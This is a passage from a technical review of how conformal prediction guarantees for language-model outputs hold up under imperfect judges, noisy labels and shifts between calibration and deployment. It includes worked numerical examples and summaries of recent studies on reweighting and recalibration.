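The 8% has to come from filtered outputs. The filter keeps the claims with the highest scores, and if the scorer and the judge are built on similar models, they may be wrong about the same claims. The false claims that survive would then be the ones the judge is most likely to miss, so checking the judge on unfiltered claims could make it look better than it is.

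Such a check also has sampling error. If experts examine 100 passed outputs and find 8 wrong, the true share could be as high as about 14% at 95% confidence. The limit on the overall error rate then rises from 17% to about 23%.

Another measure of leniency is the share of wrong outputs that the judge misses. If the judge misses half of them and never flags a correct output, calibration at 10% allows a true error rate of 20%.

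### Judges that are only ever too strict

The guarantee still holds if the judge never accepts a wrong output. Quach and colleagues prove this for what they call a conservative admission function, which accepts a response only if the ideal rule would accept it too. Any set containing a response that this function accepts therefore contains a truly acceptable one. The true loss is then never larger than the measured loss, so a limit on the measured error rate also limits the true one.

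The same argument applies to claim filters. If the labeller never marks a false claim as true, the highest score among claims labelled false is at least as high as the highest score among claims that are actually false, so labelling errors can only make the threshold stricter.

Exact matching is roughly conservative for trivia questions. It rejects "JFK" when the reference is "John F. Kennedy", but it accepts a wrong answer only if the reference is wrong. This strictness makes the sets larger, because sampling continues until a response uses the reference's wording. Some targets may become unattainable even though the model's answers are good enough.

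The condition must hold for every output, so it is not enough for a judge to be too strict on average. Word overlap fails the condition in cases like the missing "no" in the X-ray report.

### Random mistakes in the labels

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, tested what happens when calibration labels contain random mistakes. In their method, a language model judges which of two responses to a prompt is better. The system accepts the verdict only if an uncertainty score is below a calibrated threshold, and abstains otherwise. To compute the score, it queries the model twice, with the responses in opposite orders, and averages the probabilities. A verdict counts as correct if it matches a human preference. The researchers removed pairs between which people had no preference.

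The aim is to keep the error rate among accepted verdicts at or below α. The rule picks the most permissive threshold at which the number of accepted errors is at most α times the number of accepted verdicts, minus one. With 200 accepted verdicts and α = 0.1, it allows up to 19 errors.

The theorem is stated for any uncertainty score, but a simple example contradicts it. Suppose the score is pure noise and the model is wrong on 20% of pairs. In about 11% of calibration sets, the ten verdicts with the lowest scores are all correct, which is enough for the rule to start accepting verdicts at α = 0.1. But 20% of the verdicts it accepts on new pairs would be wrong. The proof treats the threshold as if it depended on the new case in the same way as on the calibration cases, which can fail because the loss is not monotone. The evidence for the method is therefore experimental. With the real score,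 average error rates in the main tests were between 9.7% and 9.9% for a 10% target.

For the noise test, Badshah and colleagues flipped up to 20% of the calibration labels at random and left the test labels unchanged. They used four models and three benchmarks, with 2,000 pairs per benchmark and 500 random splits. The table shows two of the twelve combinations at α = 0.1.

| Labels flipped | Llama-3.1-70B on RewardBench: error rate | Llama-3.1-70B: verdicts accepted | Qwen2.5-14B on MT-Bench: error rate | Qwen2.5-14B: verdicts accepted |
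|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.8% | 93.3% | 9.8% | 50.6% |
| 5% | 5.4% | 64.6% | 5.3% | 46.7% |
| 10% | 1.0% | 13.6% | 0.3% | 13.7% |
| 15% | 0.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 20% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The noise made the thresholds stricter instead of breaking the limit, and a short calculation explains why. Suppose 100 of 1,000 accepted verdicts are wrong. Flipping 5% of the labels makes 5 wrong verdicts look right, but it also makes 45 right ones look wrong. The apparent number of errors rises from 100 to 140, so the rule accepts fewer verdicts. In general, if labels flip with probability r, a true error rate e appears as

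e + r(1 − 2e).

With r = 5%, an apparent rate of 10% corresponds to a true rate of 5.6%, and the measured rates in the twelve combinations were between 4.6% and 5.6%. With r = 10%, even perfect verdicts would appear wrong 10% of the time, and with any higher r a threshold can pass only by chance.

Badshah and colleagues conclude that realistic imperfections in the labels make the system more cautious. Their test supports this only for mistakes that are equally likely in both directions. If the labeller instead misses half of the wrong verdicts and makes no other mistakes, it finds only 50 of every 100 errors. The rule then loosens the threshold until the labeller finds 100 errors in 1,000 accepted verdicts, when 200 are actually wrong.

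Real labelling mistakes may well be skewed. Language models used as judges tend to favour long answers and text in their own style. If a model with the same habits also produced the calibration labels, it would often make the same mistakes as the judge, and the labels would not reveal them.

Random labeling errors also have a larger effect when one false claim makes the whole response count as wrong. If each claim has a 5% chance of being mislabeled, a response with ten true claims has a 40% chance of having at least one labeled false.

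### Correcting for an imperfect judge

A user who cannot afford many human labels can use a few of them to measure the judge's mistakes. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, do this to test whether a system's failure rate is below a limit. People label a small set of outputs, and the judge labels both that set and a much larger one. The small set gives two estimates: d, the share of wrong outputs that the judge flags, and f, the share of correct outputs that it flags by mistake. If the true failure rate is R, the judge flags a share

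f + (d − f)R

of all outputs. The user can therefore translate a limit on failures into a limit on flags.

Suppose the judge flags 60% of wrong outputs and 2% of correct ones. If the failure rate is limited to 10%, the judge may flag at most 0.02 + 0.58 × 0.1 = 7.8% of outputs. Feng and colleagues subtract a safety margin from this limit to account for uncertainty in d, f and the observed share of flags. With 10,000 judge labels and 200 human labels, 20 of them for wrong outputs, the margin at 95% confidence is about 2.4 points. The system therefore passes if the judge flags less than 5.4% of its outputs, which corresponds to a true failure rate of about 5.8%.

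With the 200 human labels alone, the system would pass a binomial test with up to 12 failures, or 6%. This judge's 10,000 labels therefore bring no benefit. Nearly all of the margin comes from uncertainty about d and f, which more judge labels cannot reduce. With a judge that flags 95% of wrong outputs and 1% of correct ones, the system could pass with a failure rate of about 8.5%, so that judge would be worth using. The margin relies on a normal approximation, which is rough when the human sample contains only 20 failures.

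Feng and colleagues test a fixed system rather than choose a conformal threshold. The same correction can check a filter whose threshold is already fixed, provided the human-labeled sample comes from the filter's own outputs.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, examined how often using a model as a judge reduces the number of human labels needed to estimate another model's accuracy. They had eight models judge one another's answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, which gave 56 pairs of judge and judged model. Correcting the judge took fewer human labels than checking answers directly in only 6 of these pairs, and in no pair on MMMU-Pro, a similar benchmark with images. The comparison favours the judges, because it assumes unlimited free judge labels and no extra work to find enough wrong answers to label.

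A judge's overall accuracy is a poor measure of its usefulness. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy, but correcting its verdicts would take four times as many human labels as a direct check. GPT-5.5 answered about 80.5% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been nearly as accurate. The correction depends on how much more often the judge accepts right answers than wrong ones. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.5 acting as a judge accepted 84% of the right answers but also 40% of the wrong ones.

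### Errors in the human labels

These corrections treat the human labels as the truth. Choi and colleagues show that human mistakes distort an accuracy estimate in the same way as a judge's mistakes. If people mark 92% of outputs as correct, the true accuracy could be 92% with no labeling mistakes, or it could be 90% with a fifth of the wrong outputs marked as correct, since 90% + 0.2 × 10% is also 92%. Collecting more labels of the same kind cannot distinguish the two cases, so a user with one label per output cannot determine the true accuracy without knowing how reliable the annotators are.

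Human mistakes also affect the judge's estimated error rates, which then measure how often it disagrees with the annotators. Choi and colleagues correct for annotators with known error rates, but their correction assumes that the judge and the annotators err independently. That assumption can fail because plausible falsehoods can fool both. Suppose that, out of 100 wrong outputs, people notice 80 and the judge flags 60 of those, but both miss the other 20. Measured against the human labels, the judge misses 20 of 80 errors, or 25%, but it actually misses 40 of 100, or 40%.

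Choi and colleagues suggest repeated labelling, resolving disagreements and using experts, with the extra work counted in the cost of each label. Repeated labelling reveals a mistake only if at least one annotator notices it. If all the annotators accept a false claim, they need better evidence or a more knowledgeable annotator to find the error.

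## What remains of the guarantee when deployment differs from calibration (2025 and 2026)

Even perfect labels describe only the prompts and responses that someone collected for calibration. The guarantees extend only to new cases that are exchangeable with the old ones, and so statistically like them. Language models in use can break this condition in several ways:

- Users bring new topics. A filter calibrated on history questions may meet tax questions, on which the model makes more confident mistakes.
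- Users choose prompts in response to earlier answers. People with a good answer move on, while people with a bad one ask again, so hard questions become more common.
- Conversations have several turns. A later turn builds on earlier ones, including their mistakes, and so differs from an isolated prompt.
- The operator changes the model, its settings, the program that splits responses into claims, or the documents that the system retrieves. The same prompt then produces different responses or scores.

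The error rate can rise simply because users retry after failures. In the earlier example, sets of 18 draws failed on 40% of hard prompts and almost no easy ones, or 20% overall. Suppose 1,000 users each send one prompt, half of them hard and half easy, and anyone whose set has no acceptable response asks again until one does. The 500 hard prompts then lead to about 833 requests, of which 333 fail. That is 25% of all 1,333 requests, although the failure rate for each kind of prompt has not changed.

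A mismatch can also make a system too cautious. *Green SARC* (2026), on predicting the costs of AI agents, set a threshold on short conversations and applied it to long ones. Coverage rose to 98.8% against a 90% target, so the system rejected work needlessly. For dialogue, an operator can treat each conversation as one calibration case, but the guarantee then covers whole conversations, not single turns.

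Changing the context of a question can also reduce coverage. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) found that coverage calibrated at 90% on models answering alone fell to 74% when the same questions came with other agents' wrong answers.

### A change of settings can be enough

Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, kept the model and the questions the same and changed only temperature and quantization (storing the model's numbers less precisely to save memory). They tested eight models of up to about 7 billion parameters with twelve combinations of settings.

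The table shows average coverage across the eight models, with a 90% target, when the deployed model uses 4-bit numbers and a temperature of 0.5.

| Benchmark | Calibrated with the same settings | Calibrated with other settings, average | Calibrated with other settings, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (hard multiple choice) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA (multiple choice) | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
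| DBpedia-14 (topic classification) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

Changing the temperature after calibration can make a prediction set miss the correct answer. Suppose a model gives three options probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 at temperature 1, and the calibrated rule keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.25. The set contains the first two options. At temperature 0.5, the probabilities become about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, so the set contains only the first. If the second option is correct, the set now misses it, although the model still ranks the options in the same order.

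Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that either temperature or quantization can cause the problem by itself. But their averages include calibration settings that differ in both, so the averages don't isolate the harm from quantization.

Further training can have a similar effect. In *Continual Calibration* (2026), fine-tuning a model on one dataset lowered average coverage from 90% to 67%, while average accuracy stayed within five points of its starting level. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, coverage fell from 87% to 34% but accuracy changed by only two points, so monitoring accuracy alone would not have revealed the loss of coverage.

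### How much coverage a shift can cost

In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) proved a limit on the loss of coverage that holds for any data. The limit uses the total variation distance between two distributions, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

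Take the list of n calibration scores and the new score, and swap the i-th calibration case with the new case. Let dᵢ be the total variation distance between the distributions of the list before and after the swap. Then

coverage ≥ 1 − α − (d₁ + … + dₙ)/(n+1).

If the cases are exchangeable, swapping two of them doesn't change their joint distribution, so the loss is zero. If they are independent, dᵢ is at most twice the distance between the distributions of the two swapped cases.

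Suppose there are 999 calibration cases and the target is 90%, but 5% of new prompts concern a topic missing from the calibration set. The distance between the old and new distributions is then at most 0.05, each dᵢ is below 0.1, and the bound guarantees coverage of at least about 80%. In this simple case, a direct calculation gives a better bound of 85.5%, because even if every prompt on the new topic fails, the other 95% still have 90% coverage.

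The bound depends on the scores, so a new topic does not weaken the guarantee if the scores have the same distribution as before. But an operator cannot measure the distance between the calibration and deployment score distributions without labelled cases from the deployment. Barber and colleagues note that if the new cases bear no resemblance to the old ones, no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions.

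The bound is more useful when conditions change gradually, because the user can give recent calibration cases more weight. Suppose the distance from the new case grows by 0.0001 with every step back in time. With 1,000 equally weighted cases, the bound allows a loss of 10 percentage points. If each case counts 1% less than the one after it, the possible loss falls to about 2 points. However, the threshold becomes less precise, because the weights of the 1,000 cases add up to only about 99.

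Barber and colleagues also showed that shuffling data before a test can hide drift. On Australian electricity data in the original order, ordinary conformal prediction covered 85.2% of cases against a 90% target. It covered 89.9% after the researchers shuffled the data. Weighting recent cases more heavily raised coverage to 89.0% on the data in the original order. The random splits common in studies of language models would hide drift in the same way.

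### Calibrating a filter on another model's claims

In their study of retrieval-augmented generation, Chen and colleagues tested conformal factuality when the calibration claims come from a model other than the one deployed. They used Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and SmolLM2-360M to answer biography requests, mathematics problems and Google queries. They set the threshold using either 50 of the labelled GPT-4 examples from Mohri and Hashimoto's experiment or 50 of the deployed model's own responses.

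With the GPT-4 examples, the share of outputs without a false claim could fall below the target, especially when the target was high. For Qwen3-4B, the drop was large on mathematics problems. Some scorers based on entailment models seemed robust to the change, but with them the filter kept far fewer true claims. Their apparent robustness did not carry over to Llama-3.2-3B. Chen and colleagues plot these results but do not state exact rates.

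They conclude that calibration data must come from the same generator and scorer as the deployed system. The test supports caution, but more than the generator changed. GPT-4 split the old responses into claims and people labelled them, whereas GPT-5-nano did both jobs for the new ones. The labeller alone could matter, since GPT-5-nano disagreed with each of two student annotators on about 23% of 200 biography claims. (The students disagreed with each other on 27%.)

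With only 50 calibration cases, coverage can also fall short by chance. Even when the cases are independent and match the deployment, about 43% of calibration sets of this size give true coverage below a 90% target. A small shortfall is therefore weak evidence that the change of model reduced coverage, but the large shortfall on mathematics is harder to explain by chance.

The study did not test a change in the retrieval source, so a deployment with missing or outdated documents could do worse than the reported results suggest.

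### Planting false claims in the responses

In another test, Chen and colleagues kept the calibration data unchanged and replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in each test response with false ones written by GPT-5-nano. They then asked the model whether it might plausibly have made each false claim itself, and generated a new one if the answer was no.

For all the models and datasets tested, the share of outputs without a false claim fell sharply as the number of planted claims rose. On mathematics problems, it fell rapidly even when only 10% of the claims were false. Setting a very high target could raise the share again, but the filter then deleted most of the true claims.

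A fall this steep is unsurprising, because a response counts as an error if even one false claim survives. Suppose a filter keeps 90% of responses free of false claims, and each planted false claim has an independent 10% chance of surviving. In a response with 20 claims, planting two lowers the chance of an error-free output to 73%, planting five lowers it to 53%, and planting ten lowers it to 31%.

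Chen and colleagues then planted false claims in the calibration responses too, varying the rate there while keeping it at 25% in the test responses.

| False claims planted in calibration | Result with 25% planted in the test responses |
|---|---|
| 10% | Correctness still below target |
| 25% | Correctness restored to target, but many more empty outputs |
| 50% | More cautious than necessary, with very restrictive filtering |

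The matching rate restores the guarantee by making the threshold stricter, and the scorer does not get better at detecting false claims. The share of non-empty outputs fell most on mathematics problems. To use this fix, an operator would need to know roughly how many false claims to expect and how convincing they will be.

### Reweighting when only the mix of prompts changes

If only the mix of prompts has changed and the system behaves as before on each prompt, the user can make a less drastic repair by weighting each calibration case by how common its prompt is in deployment relative to calibration.

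In the earlier example with 800 well-known and 200 obscure subjects, a single threshold left errors in 5% of the well-known cases and 29.5% of the obscure ones, just under 10% overall. If users start asking about both equally often, the error rate rises to about 17%. Reweighting gives each well-known case a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each obscure case a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The stricter threshold might then leave errors in 2.5% of well-known and 17.5% of obscure cases, which again averages 10%. (The exact rule is slightly stricter because it also reserves some weight for the new case.)

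Reweighting the calibration data requires no new labels, but the user has to know the weights. If prompts fall into two groups, the user can get the weights by counting how many prompts from each group appear in calibration and in deployment. For arbitrary text, the user usually trains a classifier to tell calibration prompts from deployment prompts and converts its probabilities into weights. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, consider this infeasible on raw text because there are too many possible prompts.

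Lin and colleagues' method turns each prompt into a list of 384 numbers, with similar lists for prompts that have similar meanings. A classifier then estimates the weights from these lists, using a batch of unlabelled prompts from the new topic. A new prompt very unlike the old ones could get so much weight that the threshold becomes infinite, so the method replaces each new prompt's weight with the largest weight of any calibration case. This also gives one threshold for the whole batch.

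With this replacement, the method no longer guarantees the full target. Lin and colleagues prove a bound like that of Barber and colleagues. The possible shortfall from the target is small if the heavily weighted calibration cases have scores distributed like those of the new case. If a few calibration cases have nearly all the weight, the method becomes very conservative. When the effective number of calibration cases falls below nine, a 90% target requires returning every option.

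The experiments used multiple-choice questions from 17 subjects, calibrating on one subject and testing on another in all 272 combinations. With ordinary conformal prediction, each of the 16 models had coverage well below the 90% target on some combinations, and several models missed the target on more than half of them. The new method raised median coverage for every model and helped most where the shortfall was largest, but it produced somewhat larger prediction sets. The experiments did not include open-ended answers.

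Weighting prompts cannot correct for a change of model, settings or claim splitter, because the prompts may be the same as before. All the weights would then be 1, and the threshold would not change.

### Guarantees for changes named in advance

A user who cannot estimate the new mix of prompts can use a threshold that works for a whole class of mixes. The conditional method of Gibbs and colleagues, which guarantees coverage within groups, also provides such a threshold. If the groups are topics, average coverage holds however the topics' shares change, as long as the distribution of prompts within each topic stays the same. The user has to list the topics and label enough cases of each.

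In *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, Jessica Hullman warns against presenting such methods as robust without further knowledge. She points out that even this method requires the analyst to choose a class of functions that covers the expected shifts. She also objects to critics who dismiss all conformal methods because the simplest one covers only the average case.

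Another option is to assume a limit on the size of the change. If calibration cases are independent draws from one distribution, and the new distribution is within a total variation distance of 0.05 of it, coverage can drop by at most 5 percentage points. A user who wants at most 10% errors can then calibrate for 5%. The theorem assumes the 0.05 limit and provides no evidence for it.

Doula and Mühlhäuser handle changes in settings by calibrating a threshold for each of the twelve combinations and using the most permissive one, which gives the largest sets. This restored coverage in nearly all their tests. An operator who has a complete list of possible settings can do the same.

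### Declining prompts that look unfamiliar

A system can also test whether a new prompt fits the calibration data and decline to answer if it does not. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SConU*, do this by comparing the model's uncertainty about the new question with its uncertainty about the calibration questions. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of calibration questions with at least as much uncertainty)/(n+1).

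If three of 99 calibration questions have at least as much uncertainty as the new one, the p-value is 4/100. This is below the cutoff of 0.05, so the system declines to answer. Under exchangeability, the system declines to answer at most 5% of prompts.

In one experiment, researchers calibrated Llama-3.1-8B on psychology questions for a maximum error rate of 28%. On mathematics questions, the error rate reached 83%. When the system declined the questions that failed the test, the error rate on the rest fell to 15%. A stricter variant, which ignores calibration questions whose answer sets omit the correct answer, removed the remaining violations in other combinations of subjects, again counting only the questions that the system still answered.

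The test requires no labels for the new prompts, but it detects only unusually high uncertainty. If the model is confidently wrong about a new topic, prompts on that topic pass the test. Passing also doesn't establish exchangeability, just as a large p-value doesn't prove a hypothesis true.

In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with distance from the calibration data. Some unfamiliar inputs were easy, while some knowledge questions that looked familiar got confident wrong answers. The researchers therefore used distance only to choose between thresholds, which changed the results little.

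Saeed and colleagues' system chooses among fixed options and abstains when a learned risk score is too high. On shifted data, the error rate among its answers exceeded a 10% target in 3 to 5 of 27 tests. A system that answered only when a conformal set contained a single option exceeded the target in 9 to 14 tests, although such sets guarantee coverage, not the error rate among answers. Saeed and colleagues prove a guarantee for known conditions that each have labelled data, and state that no guarantee is possible for unseen shifts.

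### Recalibrating on deployment data

Defenders of conformal methods can reply that old calibration data causes these failures, not the theorems. If the operator regularly labels a random sample of recent responses and sets a new threshold, the calibration cases again resemble the new ones. The experiments support this for changes that have already happened. When Doula and Mühlhäuser calibrated with the deployed settings, coverage returned to about 90%.

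*Continual Calibration* compared several ways to recalibrate Llama-3 8B after a series of fine-tuning tasks.

| Strategy | Coverage lost, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Keep the old threshold | 33.1 |
| Recalibrate on the latest task only | 12.8 |
| Recalibrate on all tasks together | 5.6 |
| Recalibrate for each task with 200 cases | 1.8 |
| Recalibrate for each task with 1,000 fresh cases | 1.1 |

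Two hundred cases per task did nearly as well as 1,000 on average, though each threshold is less precise.

In classification, the correct answers stay the same when the model changes, so the operator can reuse the labels and only has to run the new model on the old questions. A new model that writes biographies, however, makes new claims, and someone has to check them. At 20 claims per response, 1,000 responses require 20,000 judgements, or about 330 hours at one minute each. Using 200 responses reduces this to 4,000 judgements, but setting separate thresholds for ten topics, with 200 responses for each, would raise it to 40,000.

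The sample also has to be random. If staff label only the responses that users complain about, the calibration set will contain too many errors and the filter will delete more than it needs to. Frequent recalibration adds another risk. If an operator recalibrates every month for a year at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one of the twelve thresholds misses its target can be as high as 46%, assuming independent samples. Keeping that chance below 5% for the whole year requires a stricter test each month, and so more labels or more deleted text.

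Adaptive conformal inference avoids separate rounds of calibration by adjusting the target level after each observed success or failure. In *Green SARC*, this brought coverage on the long conversations back to 90.0%. Making the same adjustments for the truth of claims would usually require someone to check the claims first, whereas the true cost of a task is known once the task is finished.

An operator can recalibrate for a planned model update before launch by running the new model on recent prompts and labelling the responses. The operator can't prepare this way for a change in what users ask, because it comes without warning. After an abrupt change, with the 1% discounting in the earlier example, the bound of Barber and colleagues allows coverage to fall by more than 5 percentage points until about 300 new labelled cases have arrived.
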